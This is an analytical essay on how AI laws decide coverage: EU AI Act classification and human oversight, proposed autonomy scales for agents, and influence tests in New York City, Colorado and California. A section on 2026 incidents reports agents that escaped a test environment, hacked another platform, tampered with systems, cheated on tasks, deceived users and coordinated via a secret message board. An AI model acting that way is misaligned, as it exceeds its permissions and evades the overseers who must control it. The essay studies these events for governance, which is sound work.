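The profiling rule applies even if the person profiled isn't the one the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, software compares recruiters' choices with past hiring patterns and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It might have qualified for the exemption under the third condition, but it doesn't because it profiles the recruiters. So for most tools that evaluate individuals, how much they influence a decision doesn't affect whether they are exempt. The exemption is mainly useful for software that handles documents.

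### Ranking applicants and reformatting their files

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a job. One program predicts how well each applicant would perform and ranks them. Another puts every CV into the same layout so that a recruiter can read them more easily. Under the draft guidelines, the two programs would probably be classified as follows.

| | Ranking tool | Reformatting tool |
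|---|---|---|
| Use listed in Annex III? | Yes, evaluating candidates | Possibly, as part of recruitment |
| Narrow procedural task? | No, because it ranks people | Yes |
| Improves completed human work? | No, because nobody has assessed the applicants yet | No |
| Detects patterns in past decisions? | No | No |
| Preparatory task? | No, because it evaluates each applicant | Probably |
| Profiling? | Yes | No |
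| Result | High-risk | Not high-risk |

McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* confirms that the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates. The ranking tool stays in that category whether the recruiter automatically interviews the top 20 or reads all 500 files. By contrast, a recruiter who seriously considered every file would probably take the decision outside GDPR Article 22.

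The reformatting tool can still do harm. If it drops a page or misreads a date, a qualified applicant may seem to lack the required experience. It loses its exemption if it starts hiding documents or marking some as more relevant.

The two programs may count as one system if they work together. The European Commission would assess connected components as a whole where their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. If the reformatting tool extracts each applicant's work history and passes it to the ranking tool, the reformatting tool's provider may be unable to claim the exemption. This prevents a company from using the exemption by splitting a ranking tool into seemingly harmless modules. The CJEU had a similar concern in SCHUFA.

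It is less clear how much weight regulators will give to how people use a tool in practice. According to Mondaq's *The EU's New High-Risk AI Rulebook*, it matters under the draft whether decision-makers systematically rely on AI-generated rankings and scores. But the classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, and the provider has to classify the tool before selling it.

### Self-assessment and delay

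The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission wants this document to identify the relevant condition and explain why the system doesn't perform profiling. National authorities can ask for the document, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

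This arrangement saves regulators from examining every document-sorting program. However, providers have a strong incentive to claim the exemption, because it removes the high-risk duties for both them and their customers. An authority may not discover a mistake until someone complains, and a rejected applicant may not know the system exists. The 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement but removed two items that providers must enter.

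The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and consulted on it until 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

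The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council agreed to a delay, and the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the duties would have begun.

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of a use in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
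| High-risk because of a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union says it delayed the duties because technical standards and national enforcement authorities were late. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling new copies of the same model. An applicant-ranking tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt from the high-risk rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Because the duties have not started, nobody yet knows how well they protect people.

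### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The article also requires measures that help them remain aware of automation bias, "in particular" when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. The drafters thus recognised that advisory systems need safeguards even when a human makes the decision.

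Autonomy does matter in Article 14, which requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. This is a more sensible role for autonomy than deciding whether the law applies. A system that acts by itself may need an alarm and a reliable way to stop it, while reviewers of an advisory system need time and independent evidence. A stop button would do little for the recruiter with 500 applications. If the ranking tool wrongly puts ten strong applicants near the bottom and the recruiter reads only the top 20 files, the power to override the ranking doesn't help either. To notice the error, the recruiter would have to check a sample of low-ranked files.

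For *remote biometric identification*, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the article also bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer independently rejects 80% of false matches, 4% get past both, but if each rejects only 10%, 81% do. The second check helps less if the same resemblance misleads both reviewers. Lawmakers can also waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a false match can lead to an arrest.

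Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of naming automation bias in the Act. They find it somewhat arbitrary that the Act mentions no other cognitive bias, and argue that the way it divides responsibility does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and the warnings, but the deployer decides how many cases each employee must review in an hour. The provider can only recommend a lighter workload.

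Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, because training and prompts have a poor record of reducing it. Article 14 also does not set a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch, or expressly require anyone to measure the share they do catch.

The article could still achieve a lot. An inspector can reject a system that hides the evidence behind its advice or makes a recommendation hard to override. Regulators and courts could also read "effectively" as requiring evidence from real users, such as a trial with planted errors. Without that requirement, a company might comply by adding a warning about automation bias that reviewers soon stop reading.

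### General-purpose models and military systems

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendment did not postpone these duties. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 1047 and is a similarly imperfect proxy. But a provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model. Autonomy is one of many factors the Commission may consider when designating a model.

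Article 2 of the Act excludes AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops or uses it (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This exclusion depends on purpose, so it covers both a drone that attacks without approval and software that only proposes targets to an officer. If a police force uses the same software to assess whether a suspect will reoffend, that use is not exclusively military, and the high-risk rules can apply to it.

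## Autonomy levels proposed for AI agents

The EU AI Act classifies most systems by their use. For AI agents, several researchers and companies propose returning to autonomy, with numbered levels like those for self-driving cars. Their case is stronger than the case for most other autonomy triggers. An agent may take dozens of steps, such as searching files, running code and sending messages, to reach a goal, and it can act on its own mistake within seconds, before anyone has checked its work.

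### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users give AI agents more control. All four researchers work at Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. They considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and security.

An agent that misreads a file may choose the wrong tool and build the rest of its work on the result, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake gives its user one wrong answer. Actions that look safe one at a time can also combine into a harmful sequence. An outsider who hijacks an agent gains whatever access the agent has. Developers can limit the damage as long as they control all the code an agent can run, for example by blocking messages to third parties. They lose much of that protection once the agent can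 write and run new code.

Small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the result, it finishes a 50-step task correctly about 61% of the time. A reviewer who checked every step and caught 80% of the errors would raise this to about 90%, but one who caught 10% would raise it only to about 64%. Even for agents, then, the value of a human check depends heavily on the share of errors it catches. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself, whereas a real agent may notice a failed test and try again.

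Mitchell and colleagues reason from product descriptions and earlier research and do not measure how often agents cause harm. They accept that some risks, such as inaccuracy and unfairness, exist at every level because they come from the underlying model. They would rule out only "fully autonomous" agents, which write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Ordinary coding agents routinely write and run code, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on whether a closed test environment is enough of a constraint.

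"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" cites a 1980 false alarm as a warning. Computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing several warning systems. The example supports human control, but those computers only gave advice. People caught the error because they had independent evidence, which reviewers of a decision-support system also need.

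### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosures made these dangers less hypothetical. In July 2026 the company said its agents had left a restricted test environment and breached Hugging Face's platform, and in August it published a 37-page report. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), some agents worked together and tampered with OpenAI's own systems, while others cheated on tasks unrelated to security. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed a week of the events at OpenAI's request and described how the agents coordinated through a secret message board.

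Supporters of autonomy triggers have these cases in mind because no person approved the harmful actions one by one, but autonomy was only part of the cause. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on hard or impossible tasks that led agents to cheat. Equally autonomous agents with no route to the internet could not have broken into another company. A rule that applied only to products on sale would also have missed agents that escaped during testing.

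METR scores each incident in its running list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope. In one count, 25 incidents involved both, including 5 in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents had effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This supports requiring companies to monitor their agents more than it supports requiring users to approve each action, since a deceived user may approve the wrong thing.

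Outsiders learn of such incidents mainly when companies choose to disclose them. In September, after researchers documented OpenAI agents' activity on a German-language coding forum, the company said there was no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour with real-world effects, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Carmakers, by contrast, must report a serious crash within five days.

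### What the scales measure

Most proposals have five levels but measure different things. Mitchell and colleagues base their levels on how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. The next three levels add choosing between paths, picking tools, and deciding which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, the model creates and runs new code.

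Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define the levels by what the user does:

1. As an *operator*, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
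5. As an *observer*, the user can watch the agent and switch it off but not redirect it.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, because a developer can run the same model at any of these levels. They separate it from *agency*, which they say depends largely on the tools an agent has. For example, a program that does sums all day without supervision has high autonomy but very little agency.

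*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one of four dimensions of an AI agent, along with *efficacy* (how much the agent can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. It gives AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the same autonomy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can operate a computer: 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. A trigger based on autonomy alone would treat the two alike, even though Claude scores 3 on efficacy and AlphaGo scores 1 because it can affect only the game.

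*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tries to assess an agent's autonomy from its code, without running it. The method rates what actions the code allows, where it runs, how its agents interact, whether they consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they do. Three researchers scored ten applications that use AutoGen, a popular open-source toolkit for agents. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven had agents that never consulted a user.

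This method is inexpensive and carries no risk of an agent misbehaving during the test. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well on human involvement (0.65) but poorly on what actions an application could take (0.30), which is probably the more important question for safety. Actions were hard to rate partly because developers can add their own tools, which do not appear in the toolkit's settings.

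### Who would assign the level

Feng and colleagues propose that developers apply to an outside body for an *autonomy certificate* stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level, and the body would test the agent.

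One proposed test of an agent's level starts by having it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a required success rate, it is at Level 5. Otherwise the tester offers approvals, then advice, then more help, until the agent succeeds. But an agent may need help either because its developer made it ask or because it isn't good enough to finish alone. The test could give both kinds of agent the same level, even though a better model might soon remove the second kind's need for help.

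In *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), the think tank interface proposes that courts and insurers use autonomy levels to assign liability after something has gone wrong. The proposal borrows from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which makes a company responsible when a car drives itself. Users would bear most of the liability for agents at the lower levels, and developers would bear more of it at Levels 4 and 5. At Level 5, a developer might be liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

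This use of autonomy is easier to defend than using it to decide whether a law applies, because someone who can't intervene has little power to prevent harm. But interface warns that users might deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly if they never expected to pay for the damage. It also notes that self-driving cars in Britain need official authorisation, while users of agents have no comparable approval to rely on. The autonomy level would also have to reflect what a user could actually do. Otherwise the user of a fast, opaque agent could be blamed for its mistakes, as Uber's safety driver was.

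Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, let the company that uses an agent decide how much autonomy to permit. Their employer, ExxonMobil, first rates what a system can technically do, from C1 to C5. This rating limits how high the system's permitted level can be, on a scale from A1 to A5. Reviewers then lower the permitted level until they consider the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, developers must redesign the system.

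One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the job alone, but the company requires supervision because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could do more than advise, but the company restricts it to advice (A2) because a mistake may be dangerous and the wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

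Leaving the final decision to an engineer is sensible, but it doesn't make the system's advice safe. Zheng and colleagues say that a person can catch a flawed recommendation at A2, but also that nobody can check the system's outputs against an independent record of the right answer. The engineers have automatic checks and their own expertise, but the paper doesn't report how many wrong recommendations they catch.

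| Proposal | What sets the level | Who would assign it |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much of the program's flow the model controls | Nobody specified |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | An outside certifier |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, alongside three other dimensions | Nobody specified |
| Interface | The range of tasks, who controls them, and access to outside systems | Courts and insurers |
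| Cihon and colleagues | Permitted actions and oversight, as written in the code | Anyone with the code and the expertise |
| Zheng and colleagues | Technical capability, then acceptable risk | The company using the agent |

### Layoffs and meeting rooms

A company might use one language model for two jobs. In the first, a personnel director gives it staff records and asks which 200 employees to dismiss. The model returns a list with reasons, and managers make the final choice. In the second, without human approval, the model reads calendars, books meeting rooms and moves bookings that clash.

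If the model is wrong 5% of the time in both jobs, it books an unsuitable room 50 times in every 1,000 and wrongly puts 10 of the 200 names on the layoff list. If managers catch half of those layoff errors, five people wrongly lose their jobs. The scales would probably classify the two uses as follows.

| Proposal | Layoff adviser | Room booker | Stricter treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Lowest level, since it only produces text | Fourth of five levels | Room booker |
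| Feng and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 4 or 5 | Room booker |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Low autonomy, higher efficacy | High autonomy, lower efficacy | Depends on the dimension |
| Interface | Employer mostly liable | Developer may share more liability | Room booker, for the developer |
| Cihon and colleagues | Takes no actions and always involves a user | Acts through set tools and never consults a user | Room booker |
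| Zheng and colleagues | A2, advice only | A3 or higher, since bookings are reversible | Room booker by level, layoff adviser in the risk review |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme comes closest to accounting for the danger of the layoff list. It includes "mediated" environments, in which an agent affects the world only through people who act on its output. In these environments, a substantial effect scores 3 on efficacy and a minor one scores 2. But they do not say how to combine efficacy with autonomy into a single legal category. A developer might also argue that the adviser only observes and so scores 0.

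The layoff adviser has a low level of autonomy by design. Feng and colleagues describe Level 1 as well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise, and ExxonMobil restricted its oil-field system to advice for much the same reason. This may be good practice for a developer, but it makes the lowest level a poor choice for the lightest legal duties.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to score nearly a million actions by customers' agents for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A rule that applied only at autonomy scores of 5 or higher would cover the reminders but miss the riskier retrieval of medical records.

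Anthropic chose these examples from the extremes, so they do not show that autonomy and risk are unrelated. One group of actions, which disguised a means of stealing access keys as ordinary software, scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests. Still, some uses are both highly autonomous and dangerous, and an autonomy trigger would rightly cover them.

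### Why a level does not last

An autonomy level describes how a model, its tools and its user work together, and any of these can change within a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action by default, but a user can switch to automatic approval, which moves the same product up Feng and colleagues' scale. Under their proposal, a new tool or setting would invalidate the agent's certificate until the developer renewed it, though minor changes might get a faster review. For products that change every week, certifiers would have to work very quickly or they would often certify versions that had already been replaced.

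Even a stable arrangement can be hard to rank by autonomy. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs approval only after trying several ways to find information. The answer may depend on which actions the person approves. Similarly, Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money by itself after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

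Approval also becomes routine. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750 sessions. A later Anthropic study found that average use was 20 hours a week, a long time to keep reading approval requests carefully.

However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. It acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

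The interruption rate doesn't measure what share of errors users caught, because nobody counted the errors they missed. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only about a third of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Software is also easier to supervise than most work, such as drawing up a layoff list, because users can run the code to see whether it works.

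People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns, or stretches of uninterrupted work, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds.

About 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop, though this figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million.

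Anthropic concludes that laws should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from such a policy, but its advice fits the evidence on tired and hurried reviewers, and Feng and colleagues also worry that approvers will rubber-stamp requests. Anthropic wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. To enforce that, a regulator would need evidence about real users. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite research in which some people misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

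Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. A Level 3 agent that regularly consults its user may therefore be consulting another agent without any person knowing. Cihon and colleagues found applications in which one agent consulted a human while the agents doing most of the work did not. Inspectors reading the code might record a human in the loop, though that human sees only what the first agent passes on.

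Rating the whole system, as Zheng and colleagues do, solves part of this problem. They give their data-repair system a higher capability rating than any of its component agents, because together the agents can find a gap, diagnose the cause and fix it. But this works only if one organisation knows all the parts. When agents from different companies interact, there may be nobody who can rate the combination.

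### Official frameworks for agents

Governments have mostly not adopted these scales. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven laws, guidelines and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Most authorities apply their existing definitions of AI systems, and those that do describe agents emphasise different features.

Singapore has published guidance specifically for organisations that use agents. The MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it on 22 January, and Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records a revision on 20 May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical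 controls, and enabling end users to act responsibly.

Autonomy helps determine what Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI covers, since it concerns systems that can plan, reason and act independently, but none of its four parts sets out levels of autonomy. Computer Weekly reports that the risks it addresses include unauthorised actions and automation bias. The first depends on what an agent can access, and the second on the people who oversee it. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. An AI system that advises on layoffs probably falls outside the framework if it only returns a list, though Singapore also has older guidance for other kinds of AI.

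The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent that evaluates workers can be high-risk while one that books rooms is not. Osmond and Jego object that an agent works out its own steps, so its developer can't foresee them all. They add that a company may take another firm's model, run it in a loop and connect it to a live database, which makes it harder to tell the provider from the deployer. The Act's rule on repurposed systems partly deals with this, but it can still be hard to establish which company caused a particular failure.

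The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, uses the term "agentic AI" in non-binding guidance only for systems that coordinate several agents. A law triggered by this definition would not cover a single agent with access to a company's email and bank account.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers agents under its general definition of AI. Its voluntary risk management framework describes arrangements that range from fully manual to fully autonomous and relies heavily on testing throughout a system's life. Osmond and Jego doubt that ordinary tests, which compare an output with a known answer, can cover an agent that may take different steps each time. Testers can still check whether the agent stays within its permissions, whatever steps it takes.

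Osmond and Jego reject autonomy levels altogether. In their view, a system becomes an agent when its structure changes from giving single answers to working in a loop, where it acts, observes the result and acts again. They warn that a law covering only Levels 4 and 5 would exempt many Level 3 agents that can already plan and use tools. Their test would be easier to apply than a five-level scale because an inspector can look for the loop. But it would not cover the layoff adviser if it produces its list in a single answer.

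They would have regulators examine an agent's instructions, its permissions and the barriers around it. In its early guidance, the British data protection regulator also warns about agents that have too broad a purpose or can reach more personal data than they need. Osmond and Jego reply that an agent's purpose can't broaden by itself, because its instructions and tools strictly limit what it can do. The incidents of 2026 weaken that reply, because agents got past restrictions that their developers had set, although mistakes in those restrictions helped them.

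## Laws that ask how much a system influences a decision

A model that only advises managers whom to dismiss ranks near the bottom of most autonomy scales proposed for AI agents. An influence trigger depends instead on how much the managers rely on the model's advice. New York City, Colorado and California have each tried to write such a trigger. New York City's covers hiring and promotion, while the two states' triggers also cover loans, housing and other services. All three had to define how much influence is enough, and all three revised their definitions.

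### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, has applied since July 2023. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if employers use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, the employer has published a summary of the results, and applicants have received notice. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 48% of men and 47% of women, the women's *impact ratio* is about 0.98. The law sets no minimum ratio.

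The law was narrowed before it passed. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the original proposal was meant to cover most automated hiring tools, and that the words "substantially assist or replace" were added later. Even so, "assist" seemed to cover a score that a recruiter merely took seriously.

The city's enforcement agency then defined the phrase. In the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), its second draft, the department explained that it had modified the definition of a covered tool "to ensure it is focused". The test in that draft reappears word for word in the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer's use of a tool counts only if the employer does one of the following:

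- relies solely on the output, considering no other factors
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions

Under this test, a tool has to dominate the decision, not just assist it. But the department widened the rule in another respect by dropping a requirement that developers had refined the software with test data or a similar technique. It also confirmed in a revised example that a tool that only screens CVs at an early stage still needs an audit.

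The comparison of weights is easy to manipulate. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 30% of an applicant's total mark, the interview 25%, experience 25% and a work sample 20%. The score is the heaviest criterion, so the law applies. If the employer merges the interview and the work sample into one criterion worth 45%, the law no longer applies, although every applicant's total stays the same.

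A factor's assigned weight can also differ from its actual influence. Suppose a score counts for 40% of an applicant's total and an interview for 60%. If scores range from 20 to 90 while interviewers give everyone between 70 and 80, the score can move the total by 28 points and the interview by only 6. Many recruiters assign no weights at all, so the employer has to judge from their habits how much weight they give the score.

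### Audits that never appeared

Employers decide for themselves whether a hiring tool "substantially assists" their decisions, and they do not have to tell anyone what they concluded. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, much as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An employer that posts neither may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have concluded that its tool does not "substantially assist" anyone. Since outsiders can't tell which is true, Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" and do not count it as a breach.

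Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may really produce such similar results across groups, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

A wider search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had a similar result. They found 44 public audit reports by November 2024, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

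New York's State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible breaches where the city had found one. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city department responsible had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants who do not know that software screened them are unlikely to complain.

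The gap between 17 and one suggests that the silence is due partly to weak enforcement, not only to the law's wording. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections would help with employers that hide a covered tool, but less with those that have a defensible argument about how much weight they give a tool's output.

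The law may also have changed behaviour in a way that audit counts don't show. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city had not yet brought a case.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado initially set a much lower threshold. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. According to Alston & Bird's summary, a system was high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision in areas such as employment, education, lending, housing and health care. The Act's definition of "substantial factor" required only that an AI output assist the decision and be capable of altering its outcome. A score could meet that definition even if the recruiter would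 have rejected the applicant without it.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Opponents thought it would drive companies away, and Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the state senate, spoke of a "chilling effect on attracting tech businesses" in CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*. Attempts to amend the Act failed in 2025, and the legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the Act, the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

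Colorado's 2024 Act never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, and that it applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that people use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a *de minimis*, or negligible, factor, and it must actually affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the options. The 2024 Act required only that an output could change the result.

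The legislature also lightened the duties, replacing the duty of care against discrimination with notices and individual rights, though existing discrimination law still applies. An employer that uses a covered tool in rejecting an applicant must explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and may not simply default to the tool's output.

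The law covers decisions about public benefits but excludes activities related to fraud prevention. It may therefore not cover software that labels a benefits claim "likely fraud", one of the systems that motivate this debate, no matter how closely officers follow the label.

### How small is negligible?

The legislature left it to the attorney general to clarify "materially influence". In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on two alternative standards. Under one, a factor is negligible only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it is not negligible merely because something else mattered more. Under the other, a factor is negligible if it is not a "substantial factor", and it may fall short of that when independent evidence played a significantly larger role.

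Under both standards, an output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerns the person the decision is about, the decision-maker saw it or it determined what they saw, and the decision matches it. The deployer can rebut this presumption, but the evidence required differs. Under the trifling-factor standard, a deployer might show that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output. Under the substantial-factor standard, it might show that someone with the necessary authority and understanding reviewed substantial other information that supported the decision. A recruiter who read the score first and then found reasons for it in the file could fit the substantial-factor description without having judged independently.

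Business groups wanted the narrower reading. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, complained that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, asked for a standard based on human involvement and a statement that automatically sorting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. But EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer and children's organisations urged stronger rules in October.

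The department's interim draft of 6 October adopted the substantial-factor standard, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The draft revived a phrase the legislature had just repealed, but with nearly the opposite effect. In 2024 "substantial factor" meant any output that could change the result, whereas the draft's definition excludes outputs that mattered much less than other evidence.

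Crenshaw still objected to the presumption, because it applies even to a trained reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion independently. In his view it "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". He is right that agreement alone does not show influence, since two good judges of the same evidence will often agree. But the presumption can be rebutted, and the employer has the records that could disprove it.

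### California's shrinking definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) issued California's rules under the state's consumer privacy law. The agency narrowed its definition of automated decision-making technology with each main version of the rules.

| Version | Human decisions within the definition |
|---|---|
| December 2023 draft | Those the technology helps to "facilitate" |
| November 2024 draft | Those it helps to "substantially facilitate", as a key factor |
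| Final regulations, from a May 2025 revision | Those it replaces or "substantially" replaces |

The first draft, which Syrenis quotes, would have covered almost any score that helps someone make a decision. Debevoise's *CPPA Proposed Rulemaking Package Part 2* (2025) noted that even the November 2024 version was broader than other regulators' definitions because it included technology that supports a human's decision.

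The agency retreated after broad criticism. Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution so as not to stifle the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The statute authorised rules on "automated decisionmaking", and one commenter argued in the CPPA's published file that the draft would use that power to regulate human decisions. This is a serious difficulty for any regulator who tries to base an influence trigger on a law about automation.

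In California's final regulations, to "substantially replace" human decision-making means to use a system's output to make a decision "without human involvement". According to Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. California therefore ended up with an autonomy trigger. The regulations apply if the reviewer only clicks "approve", but not if the reviewer reads everything and then follows the software every time.

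### One hiring tool under three laws

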